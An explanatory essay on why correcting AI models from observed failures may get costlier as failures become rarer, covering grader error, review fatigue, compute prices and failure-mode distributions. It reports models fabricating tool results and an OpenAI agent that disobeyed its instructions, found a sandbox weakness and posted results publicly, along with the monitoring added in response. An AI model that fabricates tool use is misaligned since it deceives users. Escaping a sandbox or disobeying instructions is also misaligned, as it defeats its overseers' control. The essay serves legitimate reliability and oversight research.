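# The cost of finding failures to correct as AI models fail less often

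## How correction from failures works, and why it might stop scaling

Developers improve AI models partly by catching the models' mistakes. Someone notices that a model gave a wrong answer, wrote a harmful reply or took an unauthorised action, and the developer changes the model so that it does this less often. A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a stated standard. The *correction loop* is the cycle of finding failures, confirming them, training or patching the model against them, and testing again.

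Correction from failures needs failures to work on, and a model produces fewer of them as it improves. A developer who reads a few hundred replies can find several failures if the model fails once in a hundred replies, but will almost certainly find none if it fails once in a million. Developers may therefore run out of failures to correct before the model becomes very reliable. Rare failures can still be numerous if enough people use the model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that more than a billion people may one day run AI agents (models that act through software as well as writing text) at the same time, and then even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

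### One failure, followed through the loop

For example, an assistant that can search the web might sometimes claim to have searched when it did not. A user asks when a museum closes. The assistant replies that it has checked the museum's website and that the museum closes at six, but the software's record of the conversation contains no search.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI count failures of this sort in a category called "Lying About Tools", which covers replies that misstate what a tool returned or invent a result that no tool produced. In ChatGPT traffic from March 2026, GPT-5.4 did this in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 480. That number is a *failure rate*, the share of outputs that are failures on a stated distribution of inputs. The distribution has to be stated because the same model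 might have a very different rate on another one, such as long programming jobs. Here it is ordinary ChatGPT use, excluding business accounts, conversations with attached files and a few other kinds of traffic. The *target distribution* is normally the inputs and outputs that occur when people use the unmodified model, and the failure rate on that distribution is the one a developer ultimately wants to lower.

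First, someone has to discover the museum reply. This may not happen, because the reply sounds reasonable and the user may never learn that it was invented. The developer might find it in a random sample of logged conversations, or a tester might provoke a similar reply on purpose.

The next step is to flag failures using a *grader*, which is a person, program or model that judges whether an output is a failure. People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so Williams and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, with a written prompt for each category. A grader is only as good as its standard, and it is easy to choose the wrong standard for tool use. If the search tool runs but returns nothing usable, an assistant that admits this and one that makes up a closing time both fail to provide what the tool should have supplied. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026)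 reports that existing tests of tool use do not separate the two. To distinguish them, the study gives its grader the tool's actual response and has it classify each reply as an honest report, unfaithful refusal, hedged answer or fabrication.

Once the grader marks the museum reply, it is a *flagged failure*. It may not be worth training on, because the grader may have overlooked that the assistant looked up the closing time four messages earlier. A flagged failure that further review finds to be real is a *confirmed failure*. Review takes people's time. For example, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to catch sentences in which a story character gets hurt, and looked for injuries that it missed. Two contractors labelled each candidate that testers had written with the project's search tool, and a third broke ties.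 The 206.8 in the OpenAI figures, by contrast, counts flagged failures. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but acknowledge that the graders may still be imperfect.

After confirming a failure, the developer can train the model on the museum question with an honest reply, or reward replies that agree with the tool record and penalise those that do not. Correcting one example is rarely worth much by itself. The developer hopes the example belongs to a *failure mode*, a group of failures with a common cause, so that one fix can remove them together.

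*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) contains an unusually clear case of many failures sharing one cause. Across 13 models, the share of runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5%, counting only runs that the study classed as semantically wrong. For the proprietary models, 469 of these runs contained no tool call. In 462 of the 469, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in one go. The surrounding software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer gave whatever result the model expected. A small change to the software, making the model stop and wait after each tool request, would plausibly remove most of these failures without any training. The museum reply might have a similar cause, or it might come from a habit the model learned in training, and a single example isn't enough to tell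 which.

Finally, the developer retests the model by asking the museum question many times, because replies vary at random and one honest reply proves little. The developer also samples new conversations to check whether the fix carried over to questions about trains and pharmacies and whether it broke anything else.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a full cycle of finding and correcting failures in a model meant to work alone for long periods. The failures appeared during limited internal use, and earlier tests had missed them. In one, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. It instead followed a public benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained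 the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the old cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, reviewers judged the missed ones to be of low severity, and OpenAI restored limited access. The monitor sometimes raises a false alarm, so a user looks at each flag and can let the model continue. OpenAI notes that the model would not necessarily attempt the same bad action again in a replay, so a replay without one is weaker evidence of a fix than it looks.

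### Estimating and collecting

A developer retests a model to estimate how often it fails, but needs a collection of failures to train it.

To estimate a failure rate, a developer has to sample from the target distribution, or from another distribution whose distortion they know how to undo. The sample can be mostly successes. In 100,000 random replies from GPT-5.4, a developer would expect about 207 flagged lies about tools, give or take roughly 14 by chance, and could tell with fair confidence whether a fix had reduced the number to 150. At a rate of 2 per 100,000, the same sample would contain about two failures, give or take one or two, and the developer could not detect a fix that halved the rate. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem with a test set of 100,033 examples, on which their best classifier missed 2 injuries and their worst missed 3. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models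 with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes random sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10<sup>-5</sup> and 10<sup>-9</sup>. Yang and colleagues argue that developers nevertheless need the estimate to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, what to fix first and where to put human overseers.

A collection can include failures from any source, provided they are real and resemble failures that happen in use. For example, it does not matter how a tester got the assistant to invent a search. Variety matters more than having a fair sample, because a developer will usually learn more from twenty failures from twenty modes than from two hundred from one.

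Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a new model would produce forbidden content more or less often than the previous one. The first used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts on which its models have misbehaved before. The second was a simulation that took a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The comparison covered kinds of forbidden content whose rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give, while the simulation predicted it in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but this gap is what we would expect if the prompts on which the last model failed are a poor guide to how often the next one will fail.

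A fair sample, in turn, is a poor way to collect rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million, according to the same study. Even with a fair sample of inputs, the estimated failure rate can be wrong. One category in the study, "calculator hacking", is similar to the museum failure: the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the simulated software and the real software.

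### The argument in four premises

No single author makes the full argument that correction from failures stops scaling, so the version below is a reconstruction from several literatures.

Its closest forerunner concerns self-driving cars. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng observe that a safer car has fewer dangerous moments, which makes it harder for its software to learn from them. Training adjusts a neural network by estimating, from a batch of data, which small change would improve it. If only one example in a million carries any information about danger, then under their assumptions the variance of that estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the uninformative examples contributed no noise. In an earlier version of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they write that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver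 would cover about 100 million miles, on average, for each fatal crash.

Carried over to AI models in general, the argument runs as follows.

1. Under random sampling, the price of a failure rises as the failure rate falls.
2. No other source of failures holds that price down for long.
3. Each remaining failure mode needs its own examples, and the remaining modes are ever rarer.
4. Nothing except observed failures can drive further correction.

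Therefore, correction loops stop scaling as models improve.

The price in premise 1 is what the developer spends on sampling, grading and review, divided by the number of confirmed failures. For the sampling part, Yang and colleagues show that a failure with probability *p* turns up on average once in every 1/*p* ordinary rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a prompt or task. At GPT-5.4's rate, finding one lie about tools takes about 480 replies on average, and at a hundredth of that rate it would take about 48,000.

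The argument needs Premise 2 because developers don't have to sample at random to find failures. They can draw from a substitute distribution that fails more often (importance sampling), search for inputs that cause failures (adversarial search), label only the outputs most likely to be informative (active learning), or wait for users to run into failures and read the deployment logs. According to Premise 2, these methods take less effort than random sampling for a while, but each eventually takes a lot of effort too. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, however, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) study models that already solve nearly all their training problems, and attribute the difficulty to poor access to failures rather than a lack of them. If that holds generally, developers can keep correcting failures by improving their access to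 them.

Without premise 3, it might not matter much that failures take a lot of work to find. If every invented search had the same cause, the developer could do that work once, find one example and fix the cause. Under premise 3, the developer fixes the big shared causes first, which leaves many small, unrelated ones that each take separate work to find.

Premise 4 rules out preventing a failure without first finding an example of it, and someone could dispute this while accepting everything above. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe one method the premise would have to exclude. A developer might estimate the probability of a bad output and then train the model to lower that estimate. If the estimate comes from finding inputs that trigger the output, this is still training on failures. If it comes from extrapolating the model's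 internal activations, nobody needs to have found such an input. Liu and Feng suggest another candidate, better general reasoning. People typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and most learn to avoid kinds of crashes they have never had.

### Three meanings of "stops scaling"

The conclusion is ambiguous, and whether it is alarming depends on the reading.

"Stop scaling" may mean only that the price of finding each failure rises. Premises 1 and 2 alone imply this. A developer could still keep correcting failures indefinitely if computing and grading got cheaper at the same pace, or if it had more money to spend each year.

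"Stop scaling" may also mean that the cost of finding each failure rises faster than the budget, or faster than the value of fixing it. If the cost rises a hundredfold while the budget rises tenfold, the developer can afford to find only a tenth as many failures as before. This matters because, under Premise 3, the developer has to keep paying to find failures. But the premises include no figures for budgets or for the value of a fix, which depends on how much people use the model and how much harm the failure does. A failure mode that occurs once in 100 million replies appears about every hundred days in a service that sends a million replies a day, but ten times a day in one that sends a billion. A fix that was not worth the money in the small service may therefore be well worth it in the large one.

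On the third reading, the failure rate stops falling however much the developer spends. Kim and colleagues show such a stall in detail. Their training method has the model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and learn from the difference between its right and wrong attempts. When all 16 are right, there is no difference, and the update is exactly zero. This happens about 98% of the time for a problem that the model gets wrong once in a thousand attempts. The starting model solved 2,455 of the roughly 7,500 training problems in all 128 trial attempts, and another 2,147 in at least 121. Ordinary training on the full set moved its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.9%.

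Kim and colleagues overcame that stall by starting the model partway into its own rare wrong attempts, so that it failed about half the time. The average then rose to 44.5%. A stall that no amount of money could fix would need a cause other than expense. For example, graders might become unable to recognise the failures that remain, or each fix might introduce as many failures as it removed. Failure rates can rise from one model to the next. GPT-5.2, the earlier model in the OpenAI comparison, lied about tools in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies, less than a third of the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4.

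## What one confirmed failure costs

Suppose a developer draws replies at random from ordinary use, and each reply has the same independent chance *p* of being a failure. Finding one failure takes 1/*p* replies on average, and finding *k* failures takes *k*/*p*. At GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools, finding twenty lies this way would take about 9,700 replies.

Those are averages, so a search may take longer. The chance that *N* replies contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so a developer who budgets for the average wait of 1/*p* replies has about a 37% chance of finding none. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3/*p* replies.

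### What a clean sample proves

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. At 95% confidence, the limit after *N* replies without a failure is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 replies without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after a million, that it is below three in a million.

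*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The same can happen in AI testing, where a thousand replies with no failures leave an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, which is higher than GPT-5.4's measured rate of lying about tools. A model that fails quite often can still get through a short test without failing.

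The approximation needs a sample of more than about 30. With five replies the exact limit is 45%, which is too high to be useful, yet safety tests commonly use only a few replies per prompt. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured what this misses in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each on a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 4,923 of the prompts drew no unsafe reply. In a separate run of 150 replies per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 drew at least one. The overall share of unsafe replies barely changed between the two runs, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five replies per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average failure rate, but far too few to find out which prompts cause failures.

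Estimating a very low average failure rate also takes many samples. With *n* samples and a true failure rate of *p*, the standard error of the observed rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so for small *p* a developer who wants a standard error of *e* needs about *p*/*e*<sup>2</sup> samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 99.999% of the time. Estimating its failure rate of 0.00001 with a standard error of 0.000001 takes ten million samples.

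At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten million samples contain about 100 failures. The relative error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of failures in the sample, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures and a 1% error about 10,000, however rare failures are. Measuring the rate to within 10% therefore takes about a hundred times as many samples as finding one failure.

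Ordinary benchmarks are much too small to measure failures this rare. On variants of one school mathematics problem, Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-20b-low fails 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.0614%, when each model answers by majority vote over 16 attempts. The second model fails 2.4 times as often as the first, but on a test of 1,000 questions each would more likely than not make no mistakes. The researchers got their estimates by sampling the failure-prone variants more heavily, but they still had to leave out some pairs of model and problem because failures were too rare to measure on their budget.

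### The price with an imperfect grader

We have assumed so far that the developer recognises every failure on sight. In practice, the developer pays for a grader to check each reply and for a person to review each one the grader flags. Let *c* be the cost of producing and grading one reply, *v* the cost of reviewing one flag, *r* the grader's recall and *f* its false positive rate.

Of *N* replies, *Np* are failures, and the grader flags *Npr* of them. It also flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* acceptable replies by mistake. The developer spends *Nc* on producing and grading the replies, plus *v* on every flag, real or false. If review always gets the right answer, it confirms *Npr* failures, and dividing the total bill by that number gives

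price per confirmed failure = *c*/(*pr*) + *v*[1 + (1 − *p*)*f*/(*pr*)].

The first term is the cost of sampling and grading, and the second is the cost of reviewing one real flag and the false flags that come with it.

To illustrate the formula, suppose grading costs a fifth of a cent per reply, recall is 80%, the false positive rate is 0.1%, and each review costs a dollar.

| Failure rate | Replies per confirmed failure | Sampling and grading | False flags per real flag | Review | Total price |
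|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,250 | $2.50 | 1.25 | $2.25 | $4.75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,500 | $25 | 12.5 | $13.50 | $38.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 125,000 | $250 | 125 | $126 | $376 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | $2,500 | 1,250 | $1,251 | $3,751 |

A false positive rate of 0.1% is excellent when failures are common. As the model fails less often, the grader flags fewer real failures but about as many acceptable replies, because almost all replies are acceptable. False flags outnumber real ones once *f* exceeds about *pr*, which in this example happens when the model fails less than once in 800 replies. At one failure in a million replies, the grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million acceptable replies to keep false flags from outnumbering real ones.

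Cheaper computing lowers *c*, which reduces only the first term. If *c* fell to a hundredth of its value, the price at one failure in a million would drop from $3,751 to $1,276. Computing would account for $25 of that, and people's time for nearly all the rest.

A developer with cheap computing can get around this by making the grader stricter and accepting that it will miss more failures. Suppose a stricter setting halves recall to 40% and cuts false positives tenfold, to 0.01%. At one failure in a million replies and the original cost per reply, this raises the cost of a confirmed failure from $3,751 to $5,251. If replies cost a hundredth as much, it lowers the cost from $1,276 to $301. Having a second model check the first one's flags works in much the same way. But a strict grader probably keeps the blatant failures and misses the subtler ones, so a developer who needs varied examples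 may pay less for a worse collection.

### How accurate graders are

Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated grader's labels with the scores one of them gave 200 replies without seeing those labels. The grader caught 76% of the failures, and 81% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 96 of the 200 replies were failures and that the grader wrongly flagged about 17 of the other 104, a false positive rate of roughly 16%. If the error rates were the same for a model that fails once in 1,000 replies, the grader would raise about 215 false flags for each correct one.

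That is almost certainly too pessimistic. In the main experiment, the same grader flagged 0.63% of the replies from another small model, Gemma 3n E4B, so its false positive rate on those replies can't have been much above that. A false positive rate depends on the outputs as well as the grader, and a set that is half failures probably contains many more borderline cases than a set of ordinary replies, most of which look nothing like a failure. Still, 0.63% is more than six times the rate in the worked example.

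A developer can measure the false positive rate on its own traffic fairly easily, by running the grader on a large random sample and reviewing the flags. Recall is much harder to measure, because the flagged replies don't include the failures the grader missed. At one failure in a million, people would have to read about 100 million random replies to find 100 failures without using the grader. The realistic option is to measure recall on failures from other sources and hope that undiscovered failures are about as easy to spot.

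Imperfect recall also weakens the rule of three. If a grader with recall *r* flags nothing in *N* replies, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(*rN*). For a million replies, 80% recall raises the limit only from 3 in a million to 3.75 in a million. But if recall on some kind of failure is close to zero, even a large clean sample is little evidence that such failures are rare. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with drug trials. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

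Some graders only compare a model's answers with an answer key, so mistakes in the key produce false flags. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong and the model errs on 0.1% of questions, false flags are about ten times as common as real mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues mention earlier work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which strong models such as OpenAI's o1 still failed on about 0.1% of problems after researchers had corrected the labelling errors. Correcting a key is a one-off expense, whereas a developer grading new conversations has to pay for checking new false flags in every batch.

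### How people handle rare failures

The formula also relies on reviewers always being right, but psychologists have good evidence that people get worse at spotting things as those things become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing the target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

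Experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners, although some of those misses would surely happen with common targets as well.

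*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to find more extreme results, which suggests some publication bias.

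Reviewers see only flagged replies, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, one in every 126 flags is a real failure when the model fails once in 100,000 replies, and one in 1,251 when it fails once in a million. The first rate, about 0.8%, is slightly below the 1% in the original experiment. The second, about 0.08%, is far below what psychologists have usually studied, since most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets in 2% to 5% of cases and few went below 1%.

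If reviewers miss 30% of real failures, the cost per confirmed failure rises by a factor of 1/0.7, from $376 to about $537 at one failure in 100,000. That increase is small next to the effect of the failure rate itself. Wrong confirmations could do more damage. If a reviewer also accepts 1% of false flags, then out of 126 flags they would confirm on average 0.7 real failures and 1.25 false ones, so most confirmed failures would be mistakes. The developer could fix much of this cheaply by having someone else check the few confirmed cases, but that check would not recover the real failures the reviewer had dismissed.

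None of these experiments involved reading AI transcripts, and it isn't obvious whether a transcript reviewer would shift toward reporting fewer failures or more. The shift toward reporting nothing was larger in studies that told people after each trial whether they had been right, and a reviewer of AI outputs probably seldom finds out. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without any feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who did this would miss fewer failures but confirm more false ones.

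*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues, in a later study, tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only one increased detection: inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. A developer could imitate this by planting known failures in the review queue. But the bursts also increased false alarms, and the developer would have to pay reviewers for the time they spent on planted cases.

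Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, and if this carries over to reading, reviewers may need shorter shifts, which would make each review more expensive.

### Falling prices against falling failure rates

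All these prices assume a fixed cost of computing, but that cost will change over a few years. The sampling term is *c*/(*pr*), so if recall stays constant, it rises only when the failure rate falls faster than the cost per graded reply. If a model fails a tenth as often after a year and each graded reply costs a tenth as much, finding a failure by sampling costs the same as before.

By one measure, the cost of computing is falling much faster than failures are becoming rarer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise work by the research group Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score, and put the fall in cost at about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18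 months. The decline is fastest when models first reach a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later.

A 75% score is a 25% failure rate, so each wrong answer cost about $1.20 to produce in January 2025 and about a sixth of a cent 18 months later, at the same failure rate. The 13-fold figure describes how the price of a failure falls when models get cheaper but not more reliable. Applying it to a model whose failure rate is also falling assumes that the more reliable model's price drops at the same pace.

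Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses data from April 2024 to November 2025 and finds that a given benchmark score gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that list prices per token (the small unit of text by which providers charge) across the whole market, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Part of the large gap between 40% and 13-fold arises because Zhu tracks prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest option. Zhu's estimate also ranges from about 29% to about 59% a year depending on the method, and his index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

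The argument depends heavily on which estimate is right. Here is how the sampling price would change if the failure rate fell tenfold in a year and the cost per graded reply followed each trend.

| Trend in cost | Change in cost per year | Sampling price after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye: fixed score, average | falls 13-fold | 23% lower |
| Roodman and Bye: fixed score, two years after models first reach it | falls 4.7-fold | 2.1 times as high |
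| Gundlach and colleagues: fixed score | falls 5- to 10-fold | the same, or up to twice as high |
| Zhu: capability-adjusted price per token | falls 1.7-fold | 6 times as high |
| Gundlach and colleagues: running frontier models | rises 3- to 18-fold | 30 to 180 times as high |

The tenfold fall in the failure rate is an assumption, and researchers have much better data on prices than on failure rates. If the cost per reply stays constant, a failure becomes cheaper to find when it becomes more common, as lies about tools did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

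Premise 1 therefore holds at any given moment, because a rarer failure costs more than a common one when everything else is equal. It is much less secure as a prediction about the next several years, because the sampling price could fall while models improve, if they improve slowly enough. A lower sampling price would not reduce the review term, but better graders could do so by reducing *f*, and so could models taking over more of the reviewing.

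### Why frontier models and long tasks may miss the decline

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a frontier developer. A developer can use any cheap model that is good enough as a grader, but to find the failures of its newest model it has to run that model. Gundlach and colleagues find that frontier models have become 3 to 18 times more expensive to run on benchmarks each year, because they are bigger and reason at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per question.

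Falling list prices may also overstate how much a developer saves on its own models. Some of the fall comes from competition, which reduces profit margins without making the computation cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues try to exclude this effect by studying only models that anyone can download and run, where margins should be thin. After also excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold annual decline to better algorithms. A developer sampling its own model benefits from the better algorithms and cheaper hardware, but not from lower margins, since it never paid a margin to itself.

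For agents, *c* is the cost of a whole rollout, which may involve hours of work. If a rollout costs $2 instead of a fifth of a cent, every figure in the sampling column of the first table is a thousand times higher, and one confirmed failure at a rate of 1 in 100,000 costs $250,000, not including review. Some tasks cost far more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 on a reasoning benchmark at high effort.

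Longer tasks don't necessarily make failures more expensive to find, however. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and has the same tiny chance of failing at each, a rollout costs about 1,000 times as much as a single step but is also about 1,000 times as likely to contain a failure, so the cost per failure stays about the same. Long tasks become a problem when a failure can only happen late, after the agent has hit an obstacle or lost track of an instruction. For example, a thousand short tests would probably not have revealed the behavior of the OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox.

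Evidence on whether long tasks are getting cheaper is mixed. Zhu tried to estimate the trend in price per completed task but could not tell whether it was rising or falling, partly because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example of falling cost on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, with a different model. The cost fell about threefold over those eight months, or roughly fivefold a year, but this is again the cost of reaching a fixed score.

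Reviewing an agent's work takes longer too. A dollar might pay for someone to read a short chat reply, but not to work out what an agent did over several hours and whether it had permission. If each log costs $50 to review and the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, reviewing the 126 flagged logs for each confirmed failure would cost $6,300. Cheaper computing would not reduce that cost unless it also made a better grader affordable.

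## Which failures remain after the common ones are fixed

The effort needed to find one more failure depends on the overall failure rate. The effort needed to make a model more reliable also depends on how its failures are spread across failure modes, because fixing one mode may remove most of the failures or hardly any.

To put this in numbers, let *q*<sub>*i*</sub> be the frequency of failure mode *i*, meaning the chance that a random reply contains a failure of that kind. The overall failure rate is the sum of these frequencies. Suppose the developer samples replies at random and permanently fixes each mode the first time it appears. The chance that mode *i* has not appeared after *N* replies is (1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is close to exp(−*Nq*<sub>*i*</sub>) when *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is small. On average, then,

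remaining failure rate ≈ Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> exp(−*Nq*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Failure modes much more common than 1 in *N* have almost certainly appeared after *N* replies, so nearly all remaining failures come from modes that occur about once in *N* replies or less often.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies the same formula for a learner that memorises examples and makes mistakes only on items it has never seen. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives it for any learner that masters situations one at a time, and notes that debugging researchers and neural network researchers found it independently.

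### Equally common modes and a long tail

Suppose first that a model has *K* equally common failure modes and an initial total failure rate of *p*. Each mode has frequency *p*/*K*, so the failure rate remaining after *N* samples is *p* exp(−*Np*/*K*). Each tenfold reduction takes another 2.3*K*/*p* samples, however low the rate already is. With 100 modes and an initial failure rate of 1 in 100, that is about 23,000 samples.

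Each new failure is still harder to find than the last. After 23,000 samples the developer has fixed about 90 of the 100 modes, and finding another takes ten times as long as it did at the start. But the next tenfold reduction requires only about nine more fixes instead of 90, so it takes the same total work as the first.

Now suppose a few modes are common and many are rare, with frequencies that follow the power law *q*<sub>*i*</sub> = *ci*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* is greater than 1 so that the frequencies have a finite sum. After *N* samples, the developer has probably fixed the modes with frequencies above 1/*N*, which are roughly the first (*cN*)<sup>1/*a*</sup>. The frequencies of the other modes add up to a remaining failure rate proportional to *N*<sup>−(1−1/*a*)</sup>.

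At *a* = 2, the remaining failure rate falls as 1/√*N*, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples in total. The same cut takes about 32 times as many at *a* = 3 and 1,000 times as many at *a* = 1.5.

The table shows the total samples and fixes needed by two models that both start with a failure rate of 1 in 100.

| Remaining failure rate | 100 equally common modes | Power law with *a* = 2 |
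|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,000 samples, 90 fixes | 4,800 samples, 9 fixes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 samples, 99 fixes | 480,000 samples, 95 fixes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 samples, about 100 fixes | 48 million samples, 950 fixes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 92,000 samples, about 100 fixes | 4.8 billion samples, 9,500 fixes |

The power-law model improves faster at first, because its nine most common modes cause most of its failures. After that, each tenfold reduction in failures takes ten times as many fixes as the last, and each fix takes ten times as many samples.

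The last two figures for equally common modes are averages over many such models. A remaining rate of 1 in a million means about a 1% chance that one mode with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has not been found.

A real model presumably has a finite number of failure modes, so a power law can't continue forever. Hutter shows that with a finite number of items, the error eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the rarest item. This exponential fall may not help much if the rarest modes occur once in a trillion replies.

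### When fixes are imperfect

The formula assumes that modes are independent, that fixes are perfect and that people keep using the model in the same way.

If a fix works only half the time, the developer has to see each mode twice on average, which roughly doubles the number of samples needed but doesn't change how fast that number grows. But AI models fail at random, and training might make a failure less likely without eliminating it. Suppose each fix makes a mode ten times rarer. The power-law model then needs more samples, but the remaining rate still falls as 1/√*N* at *a* = 2. In the model with equally common modes, every mode remains at a tenth of its old frequency, so each tenfold reduction now takes about ten times as many samples in total.

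A fix can also create new failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix could make a program. This risk matters more as the modes being fixed become rarer. For example, removing a mode that occurs once in 10 million replies does more harm than good, on average, if the fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a mode that occurs once in 1,000 replies. The fix would add an expected one failure per million replies, ten times as many as it removes. A developer who retests the model would find such a common new mode quickly, but would have to retest after every fix.

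Novikov considers learners that can also forget. Suppose that each time a situation comes up, the learner has a 90% chance of mastering it if it hasn't already, and a 1% chance of forgetting it if it has. The error then levels off at 0.01/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.1%, of its starting value. If training worked like this, a model that started with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would never get much below 1 in 9,000, no matter how many failures the developer found.

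### Evidence from software

Programmers have been finding and fixing rare failures for much longer than AI developers have. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, at 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time until the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th, at 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units. Testing time had risen about twelvefold, but the estimated time until the next failure had risen less than fourfold.

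If the failure rate fell as a power of testing time, these figures give an exponent of about 0.53, or *a* ≈ 2.1, which is close to the power-law example in the table. However, the figures cover only one program, and the estimated times come from a statistical model that may have partly determined the shape of the curve. Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns in their other work.

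In 1984, Adams published data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Someone testing the software on one computer would almost certainly never see a particular one of these faults, but if 10,000 computers ran the software, one of them would run into it about every six months.

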